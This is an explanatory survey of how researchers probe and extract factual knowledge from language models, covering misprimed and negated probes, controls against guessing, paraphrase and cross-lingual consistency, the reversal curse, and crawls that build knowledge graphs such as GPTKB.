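Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, kept the subject and changed the rest of the sentence. When they inserted "not" into LAMA's templates, BERT-large often gave the same answer. It completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and answered "Paris" both when asked where Marcel Oopa died and when asked where he did not die. Across 39 of the T-REx relations, its top answer stayed the same for about half of the facts. This suggests that BERT chose words that often appear with the subject, largely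 regardless of what the sentence claimed, though it does not mean that the answers to the original probes were guesses. Training can change this, as a BERT model fine-tuned on an artificial set of true and false sentences learned to classify new ones without error.

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of prompts that BERT-large had completed correctly. BERT had given Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, but when the prompt was "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___" it gave Kiev. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong.

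| Planted word | Place of birth (386 facts) | T-REx relations where subjects share an object (7,034 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| A random object | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| An object that is right for another subject | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| The same, with 20 neutral sentences in between | 98.4 | 41.2 |

The third row is a severe test because it uses the wrong answers to which BERT already gave the highest probability. But the fourth row shows that moving the planted word further from the question does little to prevent errors about birthplaces. It is therefore safer to ask each question in a fresh context, since an earlier answer in the same conversation can act as a planted word.

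The figures for names, negation and planted words describe BERT and other models of its time, and a tester would have to rerun the tests to learn whether they hold for a model from 2025 or 2026. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides newer evidence on wording. It rewords the options of multiple-choice questions while keeping their meaning. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12% to 13% in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The paper reports that frontier models are also sensitive to phrasing. Paraphrase consistency is a separate measure of how often a model gives the same answer to equivalent questions.

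### Example pairs instead of a worded prompt

A different response to the trouble with wording is to use none. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the model pairs of subjects and objects that share a relation, followed by the subject in question:

$$\sigma(x, r) = x_1\, y_1\, x_2\, y_2 \ldots x_n\, y_n\, x$$

A tester could ask for Einstein's year of birth with the input "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer the relation from the pairs. The method needs no search for templates, and the same input works for any model. It also avoids wording that hints at the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that LPAQA's template "[S] is elected ___" favours answers such as "President" and rules out "Professor".

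The number and accuracy of the examples matter because the examples have to convey the question. Given one pair, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 continued "Peter Grünberg" with 2007. Given four correct pairs, it produced 1939, his year of birth. When three of the four pairs had false years, it again produced 2007. When the input included the words "was born in", false years in the examples did no harm, since the examples only had to show the format. In larger tests, Wu and colleagues found that using many examples makes the method fairly robust to subjects unknown to the model, but not to wrong facts.

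They compared it with earlier prompts on T-REx facts, using four open models. The table gives the average share of facts the models got right.

| Input | Free answer | Choice from 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Mined prompts | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Example pairs | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The lead over handwritten prompts shrinks from 16 points to seven when the model only has to rank given options. Much of the gain in free answers therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to write. Cao and colleagues had found something similar in BERT-large. Ten example facts raised its score from 30.4% to 36.2% by helping it give the right type of answer, such as a city. Among candidates of that type, the correct answer moved down the ranking almost as often as it moved up.

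Wu and colleagues then tested 49 open models on 20,000 Wikidata facts across 50 relations. Larger models generally produced more correct facts. Versions trained to follow instructions produced fewer than the models they came from, but this may be only because the training makes a model worse at continuing a bare list.

Example pairs remove hints in the wording, but the model can also pick up ways of guessing from them. If most of the pairs end in "French", the model can repeat "French". If they pair people's names with languages, they may encourage the model to guess the language from the spelling of the name. The method therefore needs the same checks against guessing as a worded prompt.

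### How a score can hide guessing

Suppose a tester asks for the native languages of 2,000 people, of whom 700 (35%) speak French. The probe is right for 98% of the French speakers and 9% of the others, so it gets 686 + 117 = 803 answers correct, or 40%. Always answering "French" would score 35%, so the probe adds only five points. If the other 1,300 people are split evenly among 65 languages, averaging the accuracy over languages, with each weighted equally, gives about 10%.

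Neither calculation shows whether the model recognised the French speakers. That depends on its wrong answers, and the table compares two possibilities.

| | "French" as the default | "French" used selectively |
|---|---|---|
| French speakers given "French" | 686 of 700 | 686 of 700 |
| Others given "French" | 1,105 of 1,300 | 65 of 1,300 |
| Share of "French" answers that are right | 38% | 91% |
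| Overall score | 40% | 40% |

If the model answers "French" by default, its answer gives almost no information about a person, because 38% is barely above the 35% that choosing people at random would give. A knowledge base built from these answers would contain 1,105 false triples about who speaks French. If the model answers "French" selectively, it is distinguishing French speakers from others, either by recall or from their names.

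AutoPrompt's result for the positions of sports players is close to the default pattern. Its prompt answered "midfielder" more than 95% of the time and scored 41.7%, getting all 397 easy facts right and all 555 hard ones wrong.

### Controls to run

Four controls separate most of these effects. A tester should run them for each relation, since an average over relations can hide a prompt that the model always answers with "bishop".

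1. **Constant guess.** Find the most common object in triples outside the test and give it as the answer for every subject. Report its score beside the model's, and average both over objects as well as over facts. This baseline is useful beyond prompts, and it also undid a result about reading facts from hidden states.
2. **Subject removed.** Replace the subject with a blank or, for a left-to-right model, a neutral phrase such as "A person". If the top answer stays the same, the probe gives little evidence that the model knows anything about the subject. The answer may still be right, so the tester should look for support from another wording.
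3. **Random weights.** If the prompt came from training, train it again on a network of the same design with random weights. Any correct answers come from the training triples. As AutoPrompt's zero shows, a low score can also mean that the search failed on the random network, so it helps to fit a simple program to the same triples. Such a program is also the practical substitute when a company does not release a model's weights. A template that someone wrote without consulting any triples does not need this control.
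4. **Invented subjects.** Make up names, confirm that they belong to nobody on record, and put them through the same probe. The model has no fact to recall, so its answers show what the template and the name produce together. Names that look French, Italian or Japanese reveal how much the spelling contributes. A chat model should decline such questions. If it supplies birthplaces for most of the invented people, a birthplace it gives for an obscure real person needs confirmation from another source.

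## Measuring whether answers agree across wordings, languages and directions

Even a prompt that passes all four controls is only one way of asking for a fact. If an equivalent question gets a different answer, someone building a knowledge base has to decide which answer to record, if either. Testers therefore ask for the same fact in several ways and measure how often the answers agree.

### Counting agreement

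Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of equivalent wordings to which a model gives the same answer. Suppose a tester asks for Pierre Curie's birthplace, which was Paris, in five wordings, and the model answers Paris, Paris, Paris, Rome and Lyon. Five wordings make ten pairs. Only the three pairs among the Paris answers agree, so consistency is 30%, although 60% of the answers are right. If n is the number of wordings and n_a is the number that receive answer a, the formula is

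$$C = \frac{\sum_a n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This formula doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a model that wrongly answers Rome five times scores 100%. A model that correctly answers Paris three times and wrongly answers Rome twice scores 40%, because the two wrong answers also count as an agreeing pair. The measure is also strict, since one different answer among five lowers the score to 60%.

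### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this measure to BERT and related models. Their test set, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They started with LAMA's templates, added those from LPAQA that were true paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for more, and wrote others themselves. Templates for the same relation are near-equivalent, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". Graduate students checked a sample of 156 pairs and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

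Elazar and colleagues measured consistency only on the 31 relations that allow only one correct object per subject, because two different answers can both be right for the others. They also limited the models' choices to the known objects of each relation, which makes the task easier. The table gives averages over relations, in percent.

| Model | Right with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right in every wording |
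|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

BERT-large gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam (the correct answer), Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the template. Its consistency, the share of template pairs for which it gave the same answer, ranged from 92% on capitals to 44% on owners. Even for pairs that differed only in tense or word order, consistency was just 78.7%.

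Testers have to report accuracy separately because, as the first row shows, always giving the most common object is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. Similarly, among RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text, the one trained on a million tokens was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on 10 million (29.8%) or 100 million (31.5%), but also the least accurate. This may be partly because it had far fewer parameters than the others.

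### Newer models

These figures are for models from 2018 to 2020. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 later models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and let them answer freely instead of choosing from a list of candidates. They used two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and two sets of mathematics problems.

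GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini check that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information. A second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. The researchers turned off random sampling so that any change in the answer had to come from the wording.

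For the factual questions, they labelled every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose label on the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording right | Average over paraphrases | Mismatch rate | All paraphrases right | At least one right |
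|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 13.7 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

Across all models and benchmarks, paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, in both directions. GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions in their original wording. Under paraphrasing, going by the majority label, about 45 of these were no longer correct and about 46 others became correct, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

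The mismatch rate includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen 3 1.7B had a rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but got only 1.1% of the original questions right, so at least 20 of those 21.8 points must be changes of this kind. Such a change determines whether a false triple enters the knowledge base, but it does not show that the model's knowledge is unstable. The labels also hide some disagreement, because two different wrong answers, such as Rome and Lyon, would both count as "incorrect". On GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets, GPT-3.5's answers to two random paraphrases had different labels about 16% of the time and different numbers about 24% of the time.

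Larger Qwen 3 models were more accurate and had lower mismatch rates, and letting them reason at length before answering helped on average. But on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, reasoning raised the mismatch rate of the three largest Qwen models, for instance from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead another model to a wrong answer. They tested the paraphrases only on questions that the other model had first answered correctly. On PopQA questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5, the strongest model tested, answer wrongly 8.3% of the time, and at least one of five did so 17.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 37.6% and 82.2%. Ordinary users would see fewer errors, since the small model was rewarded for finding paraphrases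 that cause them.

### Agreement across languages

A tester can measure agreement across languages by applying the same formula to translations instead of rewordings. Matching each answer to an entity identifier first prevents "Hamburg" and "Hambourg" from counting as a disagreement.

*Multilingual LAMA* translated LAMA's questions into 53 languages and used them to test a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. Accuracy varied widely between languages. The language of the question also biased answers towards places where people speak it. For example, questions in Italian tended to produce Italy as a country of origin. Pooling the answers from several languages raised accuracy, which suggests that the model could retrieve some facts in one language but not in another.

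The bias towards Italy resembles the template effects in the previous section, and testers can detect it with the control that removes the subject from the prompt. They have to run that control in each language, since each may have its own default answer.

Differences in accuracy also limit how often a model's answers in two languages can agree. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in English and 20% in Swahili, and each question has one correct answer. Both answers can be correct for at most 20% of the questions, and they can match on a wrong answer for at most 40%, so agreement cannot exceed 60%. A low score may therefore only reflect weak Swahili. A more informative measure is the share of facts the model gets right in both languages, out of those it gets right in at least one, which in this example is at most one in three.

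### Agreement across directions

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model that can recall a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A knowledge base that holds the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) can answer both questions.

They first tested this with invented facts, which no model could have seen before. They trained GPT-3 further on short documents about made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts had the name first and others had the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 rewordings that kept the same order. They then asked about every fact in both directions and counted exact matches.

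| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description in the reverse test, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on documents about other celebrities with the name and description in both orders. The failure applies to facts learned in training, since GPT-4 can answer in the reverse direction when the prompt states the fact.

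Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text stated each fact in each order, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama models that were not trained to avoid such questions showed the same gap.

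Some reversed questions are unfair because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "A poodle is a dog" does not imply that a dog is a poodle. A fair test uses the proper inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of", and accepts any of the children as an answer when a parent has several.

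Models fail on reversed questions mostly because of how they are trained. A left-to-right model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." is trained to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

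In controlled tests, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found this failure under ordinary training. They trained Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with four billion parameters, on sentences about invented celebrities, and it scored close to 0% on reversed questions. In a second version, they preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to supply the name after reading the description. This raised the score to 45.0%, while BERT-large, trained with blanks as usual, reached 86.4%. When they never blanked out the name, both fell to 0%. Inside the improved models, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had stored two entries instead of one fact that works in both directions.

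*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing only the training data. These experiments used small models and invented facts, so they do not show how often the largest commercial models fail on real facts. The training text of those larger models contains famous facts in both orders, and reasoning before answering also helps with reversed questions. For lesser-known facts, asking in both directions is still safer, because a knowledge base built from questions in one direction can lack the matching triples in the other.

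### Why an answer changes

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another for any of three reasons. It may lack the fact and have produced the correct answer by chance. It may store the fact but fail to retrieve it from the second wording. Or the two wordings may differ in meaning.

Faghih and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that a correct free-text answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, because even someone who knows that the answer is a city has thousands to choose from. This underestimates how often guesses are right, since models do not choose evenly among cities. If the correct answer is a common one that a model guesses 10% of the time, and its guesses are independent, at least one of eight wordings will produce it 57% of the time. The share of questions with at least one correct answer is therefore an upper estimate of what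 a model knows.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides better evidence. It uses questions about Wikipedia facts to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall, and reports that the leading models have stored nearly all of these facts and fail mostly at recall. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reversed questions. The models may have deduced some of these answers from other facts, which would still be useful to someone building a knowledge base.

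The third explanation matters most for scores that depend on the worst answer in a set. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs. But if 3% of accepted paraphrases change the question's meaning, 14% of sets of five would contain at least one of them. GPT-5's worst-of-five error rate on TruthfulQA was 14.6%. Faulty paraphrases may not explain that figure, since the model would still answer many of them correctly, but a tester would have to check the failures by hand to rule them out.

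A tester can separate the three explanations in two steps:

1. **Supply the fact.** Put a sentence stating the fact in front of each wording and ask again. The model no longer has to remember anything. If it still fails on one wording, then that wording asks a different question or the model misreads it, and the tester should drop it.
2. **Compare with other subjects.** Ask the remaining wordings without the added sentence, first about the subject and then about similar people or things for which the answer would be wrong. Count how often the answer comes up in each case.

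Suppose a model answers "Paris" to five of eight wordings of a question about where Pierre Curie was born. If it answers "Paris" half the time when the same wordings are used for French scientists born elsewhere, we would expect about four such answers anyway, so the result is little evidence that it knows Curie's birthplace. If it does so only 5% of the time, the model has almost certainly linked Curie to Paris, but three of the wordings fail to retrieve that link. The test can't prove that a model lacks a fact, because an untried wording might still retrieve it.

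### Training and prompting for agreement

Elazar and colleagues tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it further. For each pair of wordings, they penalised the difference between the two probability distributions over possible answers, Q_n and Q_m. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \| Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \| Q_n) \right]$$

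They added this penalty to BERT's usual fill-in-the-blank task, trained the model on three relations and tested it on 25 others. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Both tasks | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Filling in blanks only | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Agreement penalty only | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

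Nearly half of the gain in consistency came from the extra training on filling in blanks. With the penalty alone, BERT became much more consistent, but its accuracy fell below the 24.4% achieved on these relations by always giving the most common object. Any agreement reduces the penalty, and the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer to every question. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) instead hid words only where Wikidata gave a single possible answer, so that the model would not learn to choose arbitrarily among several correct ones. They reported more robust recall.

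Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases from their generator. The table shows its scores, in percent, on paraphrases that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote.

| Measure | PopQA before | PopQA after | SimpleQuestions before | SimpleQuestions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over paraphrases | 15.9 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| All paraphrases right | 6.1 | 10.6 | 5.7 | 18.3 |
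| At least one right | 26.5 | 24.5 | 42.0 | 36.0 |

The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, so PopQA is the better test of whether the gain carries over. On both datasets, training raised the share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording but lowered the share it answered correctly in at least one. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The rest would be facts that a tester could have extracted before training by trying several wordings, but not afterwards.

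Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. They asked a model to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question, then give one answer after reading them all. The share of correct answers rose in six of the seven models tested, but so did the share of wrong ones. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong, mostly because it declined to answer less often. That change would make a knowledge base worse, adding about nine false triples for each true one. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in errors. GPT-4o got fewer questions right, but a larger share of the answers it gave were correct.

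Voting across separately asked paraphrases did not help in the same study. On SimpleQA, the majority label was correct more often than the original answer for only one of the 13 models, GPT-4.1, and by 0.1 points. This probably underestimates voting, because the study counted labels such as "incorrect" rather than the answers themselves. If four wordings yield Paris and five yield five different wrong cities, the majority label is "incorrect", even though Paris is the most common answer. Someone extracting triples can count answers without knowing which is correct, and can store the number of votes with each triple.

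### Consistent answers that are false

BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues list. Among facts that BERT-large got wrong in every wording, its answers agreed in 48.1% of pairs of wordings, compared with 65.2% among facts that it got right at least once. An answer that stays the same across wordings is therefore more likely to be true, but many such answers are false.

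Rewording a question changes the template but keeps the subject's name, so a wrong guess based on the name, such as "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, can recur in every paraphrase. So can a mistake that the training text repeats in many forms, such as a popular misconception. Translation changes more of the input, but names often stay the same and misconceptions spread between languages.

If a model returns the same object for a subject across several wordings of a question, that is evidence that its answer doesn't depend on the wording. A further test, relevant to whether the answer can be called a belief, is whether it stays the same when the context changes. Checking whether the answer is true requires evidence from outside the model.

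## Building a knowledge graph by repeated queries

To find facts that no tester thought to ask about, researchers use a model's answers to choose their next questions. They ask about one entity, then about each entity named in the answer, and so on, storing the triples as they go. They call this a crawl, after the programs that follow links from one web page to the next.

Researchers built graphs of this kind before anyone crawled a model. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021) filled the blanks in some of LAMA's probes with a model's top answers and used a parser to turn the completed sentences into triples. Such a graph covers only what the probes mention, but they used these graphs to compare different models, and one model at several stages of its training.

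### The crawl, step by step

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a simple version of the crawl to build a knowledge base called GPTKB.

1. Put one entity, the seed, in a queue.
2. Take the next entity from the queue and ask the model for everything it knows about it, as triples.
3. Store the triples. If the model returns an empty list, move on to the next entity.
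4. Sort the objects of the triples into named entities, such as people, organisations and works, and plain values, such as dates, numbers and phrases.
5. Add each named entity to the end of the queue, unless it has been there before.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the crawl reaches a limit set in advance.

New entities go to the end of the queue, so the program asks about everything one hop from the seed before anything two hops away. It usually stops after a set number of hops.

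Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush as their seed, in honour of the American engineer's 1945 vision of linked knowledge. The crawl then proceeded as follows:

- **One hop.** The answer about Bush gives MIT as his affiliation and Everett, Massachusetts, as his birthplace. Both are entities, so they join the queue. The number of his children (which the model got wrong by one) is a plain value, so the program stores it and asks nothing further about it.
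- **Two hops.** The program asks about MIT, Everett and the other entities from Bush's triples. The answers lead to Alan Turing.
- **Three hops.** The program asks about Turing and everything else it found in the previous round, and reaches Kyoto. Within three hops the graph also includes the Boston Tea Party and *The Times*.

Hu and colleagues consider the choice of seed unimportant because general knowledge is so densely linked that any entity connected to well-known ones should work as well as Bush.

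### What to ask for at each step

GPTKB queries a model for all the facts about an entity at once. An earlier crawler, LMCRAWL, queries one relation at a time. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built it for GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. It first prompts the model for the relations that apply to an entity, then for the objects of each relation. For Alan Turing, the relation "educated at" yields King's College and Sherborne School. The prompts contain examples from Wikidata, but the model can also generate relations that Wikidata lacks, such as "championships" in (Boston Celtics, championships, 17).

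Asking about each relation separately allows each answer to be checked. Cohen and colleagues added examples with the answer "Don't know" to their prompts, using questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, such as the birthplace of the footballer Ferydoon Zandi. They also asked for each relation in several wordings, kept only the objects that GPT-3 gave for at least two of them, and repeated the questions using other names for the same entity. In tests on 20 seeds, the "Don't know" examples raised the share of triples that were correct from 77.5% to 82.9%, but lowered the average number of correct triples per seed from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding the rewordings and alternative names raised the share to 88.3% and the average to 13.0.

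These checks require many queries. An entity with ten relations, each asked about in four wordings, takes 40 questions, and more if it has several names. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two hops because of the number of queries, and because a mistake about one entity can lead to mistakes about the entities reached through it.

The LM-KBC challenge, an annual competition, involves no crawl. The organisers supply the subjects and relations, and participants query the model only for the objects. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth edition, in which all participants had to use the same model, Qwen3-8B. They could neither train it further nor give it external documents (Razniewski, 2025). The five submissions tried techniques such as prompt optimisation and comparing repeated answers, according to *LM-KBC 2025*. A shared list of questions makes it easy to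 compare methods, but it cannot reveal an entity or relation that the organisers left out. The main difficulties are again relations with no object and relations with several (Kalo, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2024).

Hao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *BertNet*, start from a relation instead of an entity. To define the relation "potential risk", a user writes the prompt "The potential risk of A is B" and gives a few example pairs, such as (eating candy, tooth decay). Two pairs can be enough. A separate program rewords the prompt until there are at least ten versions, and gives more weight to those that fit the examples well. BertNet then searches for new pairs that fit all the versions. Its score for a pair (h, t) and a prompt p is

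$$f(h,t;p) = \alpha \log P(h,t \mid p) + (1-\alpha)\min\{\log P(h \mid p),\ \log P(t \mid p,h)\}$$

with α set to 2/3. The first term measures how probable the pair is as a whole. The second uses only the less probable of the two entities, so a very common word cannot make up for a poor partner. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion possible pairs even if each entity is a single token. BertNet therefore collects candidates with the second term, which allows it to discard most of them early, and ranks those that remain by the full score.

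This design suits small models that can fill in blanks but not follow instructions. It also handles relations that no knowledge base lists, such as "A is capable of, but not good at, B". But someone has to think of every relation, and the method needs token probabilities. Accuracy also falls as more pairs are accepted. With RoBERTa, 88% of pairs were correct when 6,700 were accepted, compared with 55% when 230,000 were accepted.

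Parović, Li and Du (2025), in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, limit the graph to one domain. The model first writes a schema for the domain. To reduce errors, the researchers use chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them and revises the draft. The schema helps keep the graph on its subject but leaves out facts that do not fit, and the verification questions require extra queries. The graphs grew to tens of thousands of entities and relations, but the model invented more as the procedure went on, and the researchers doubt that large graphs of this kind will be very useful in practice.

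### The GPTKB run

Hu and colleagues dropped LMCRAWL's separate questions about relations because asking them would have made a large crawl too slow and expensive. GPTKB uses one question per entity, so it doesn't confirm individual facts by rewording the question.

The main crawl used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and stopped at ten hops from Bush. The program queried the model about 5.8 million entities and received 101 million triples covering 2.9 million of them. This took only 27 hours because OpenAI's batch service could process up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities at the same time. The crawl and its trial runs cost $3,500 in total.

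Hu and colleagues estimated that the same crawl with the larger GPT-4o would cost about $825,000, assuming that the number of facts in a model grows in proportion to its size. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a crawl of another large model, GPT-4.1, that cost only $14,136 and took 18 days. It produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. This crawl also stopped at ten hops, before the queue was empty, so neither crawl's total includes everything the model would have produced.

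The prompts contain several instructions to prevent the model from inventing facts or drifting off topic.

| Instruction or setting | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Return an empty list for an unknown subject | Invented facts about unfamiliar names |
| Return an empty list if the subject is not a named entity | Endless questions about ordinary words and phrases |
| Give 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for others | Answers of similar length for famous and obscure subjects |
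| State at least once what kind of thing the subject is | Entities without a class |
| Be brief, and put each object in its own triple | Long phrases that cannot serve as entities |
| Restrict the output to a fixed data format | Comments and descriptions mixed in with the triples |

The model used the option of returning an empty list for half of the entities. Separating the objects that were entities from those that were not was harder. Hu and colleagues' early crawls drifted into translations and facts about language because the program kept following objects that were not entities. Existing software for recognising named entities performed poorly because it was mostly trained on full sentences, while a crawl supplies names without context. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o-mini for the sorting as well, with many phrases in each request.

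In the finished knowledge base, 860,000 entities have ten triples and 66,000 have 50. Ten and 50 both appear in the prompt's guidance on length, which suggests that the model often copied the number of triples from the prompt. If so, it may have padded some answers and cut others short.

### Whether a crawl ends

A crawl ends by itself only if the model stops naming new entities. Let N_k be the number of entities first reached at hop k, and r_k the average number of new entities that each of them adds to the queue. Then

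$$N_{k+1} = r_k N_k$$

The queue grows from one hop to the next while r, the average number of new entities that each queried entity adds, is above one. It can empty only if r falls below one. In the GPT-4o-mini crawl, each queried entity produced an average of about six triples whose object was also an entity. At that rate, the queue would keep growing as long as more than about one in six of these objects was new. A second name for a known entity also counts as new unless the program merges the two names, which GPTKB does after the crawl and *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) does during it.

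Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, confined crawls to small topics to test whether they end. They used GPTKB's prompts with an added instruction to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. The topics were ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40 index of German companies. They ran most of the crawls on GPT-4.1-mini, and all the tests cost about $80 in OpenAI fees. The table gives averages per run. All rows except the second and third are about Babylon.

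| Crawl | Runs that ended | Entities | Triples | Deepest hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 | 20 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 1,137 | 11 |
| DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 1,656 | 8 |
| Ten different seeds | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 11,871 | 20 |
| More random sampling | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 11,920 | 20 |
| Ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 30,134 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 | 23 |
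| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million | 24 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 | 6 |

The English crawls of Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini ended after about three hours. Giordano and Razniewski stopped the unfinished crawls after 96 hours, so they cannot rule out that some would have ended eventually.

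The Italian, German and French crawls did not finish. They mostly produced slight variations on entities they had already found. In Italian, for example, "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam) led to "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (the same government during the Babylonian period). The amount of training text in a language does not seem to explain the problem, since the English, Russian and Spanish crawls all finished.

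The three models that never finished failed in several ways. Llama 4 Scout produced identifiers in Wikidata's format, such as Q768509, and treated them as entities. It also strayed off topic, including Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. DeepSeek-R1 accepted "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken repeated a syllable at the end of a king's name, "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each repetition counted as a new entity. It also broke the required output format, which repeatedly interrupted the extraction. A model can keep r above one by inventing names indefinitely, even though the number of real Babylonian kings, gods and cities is limited.

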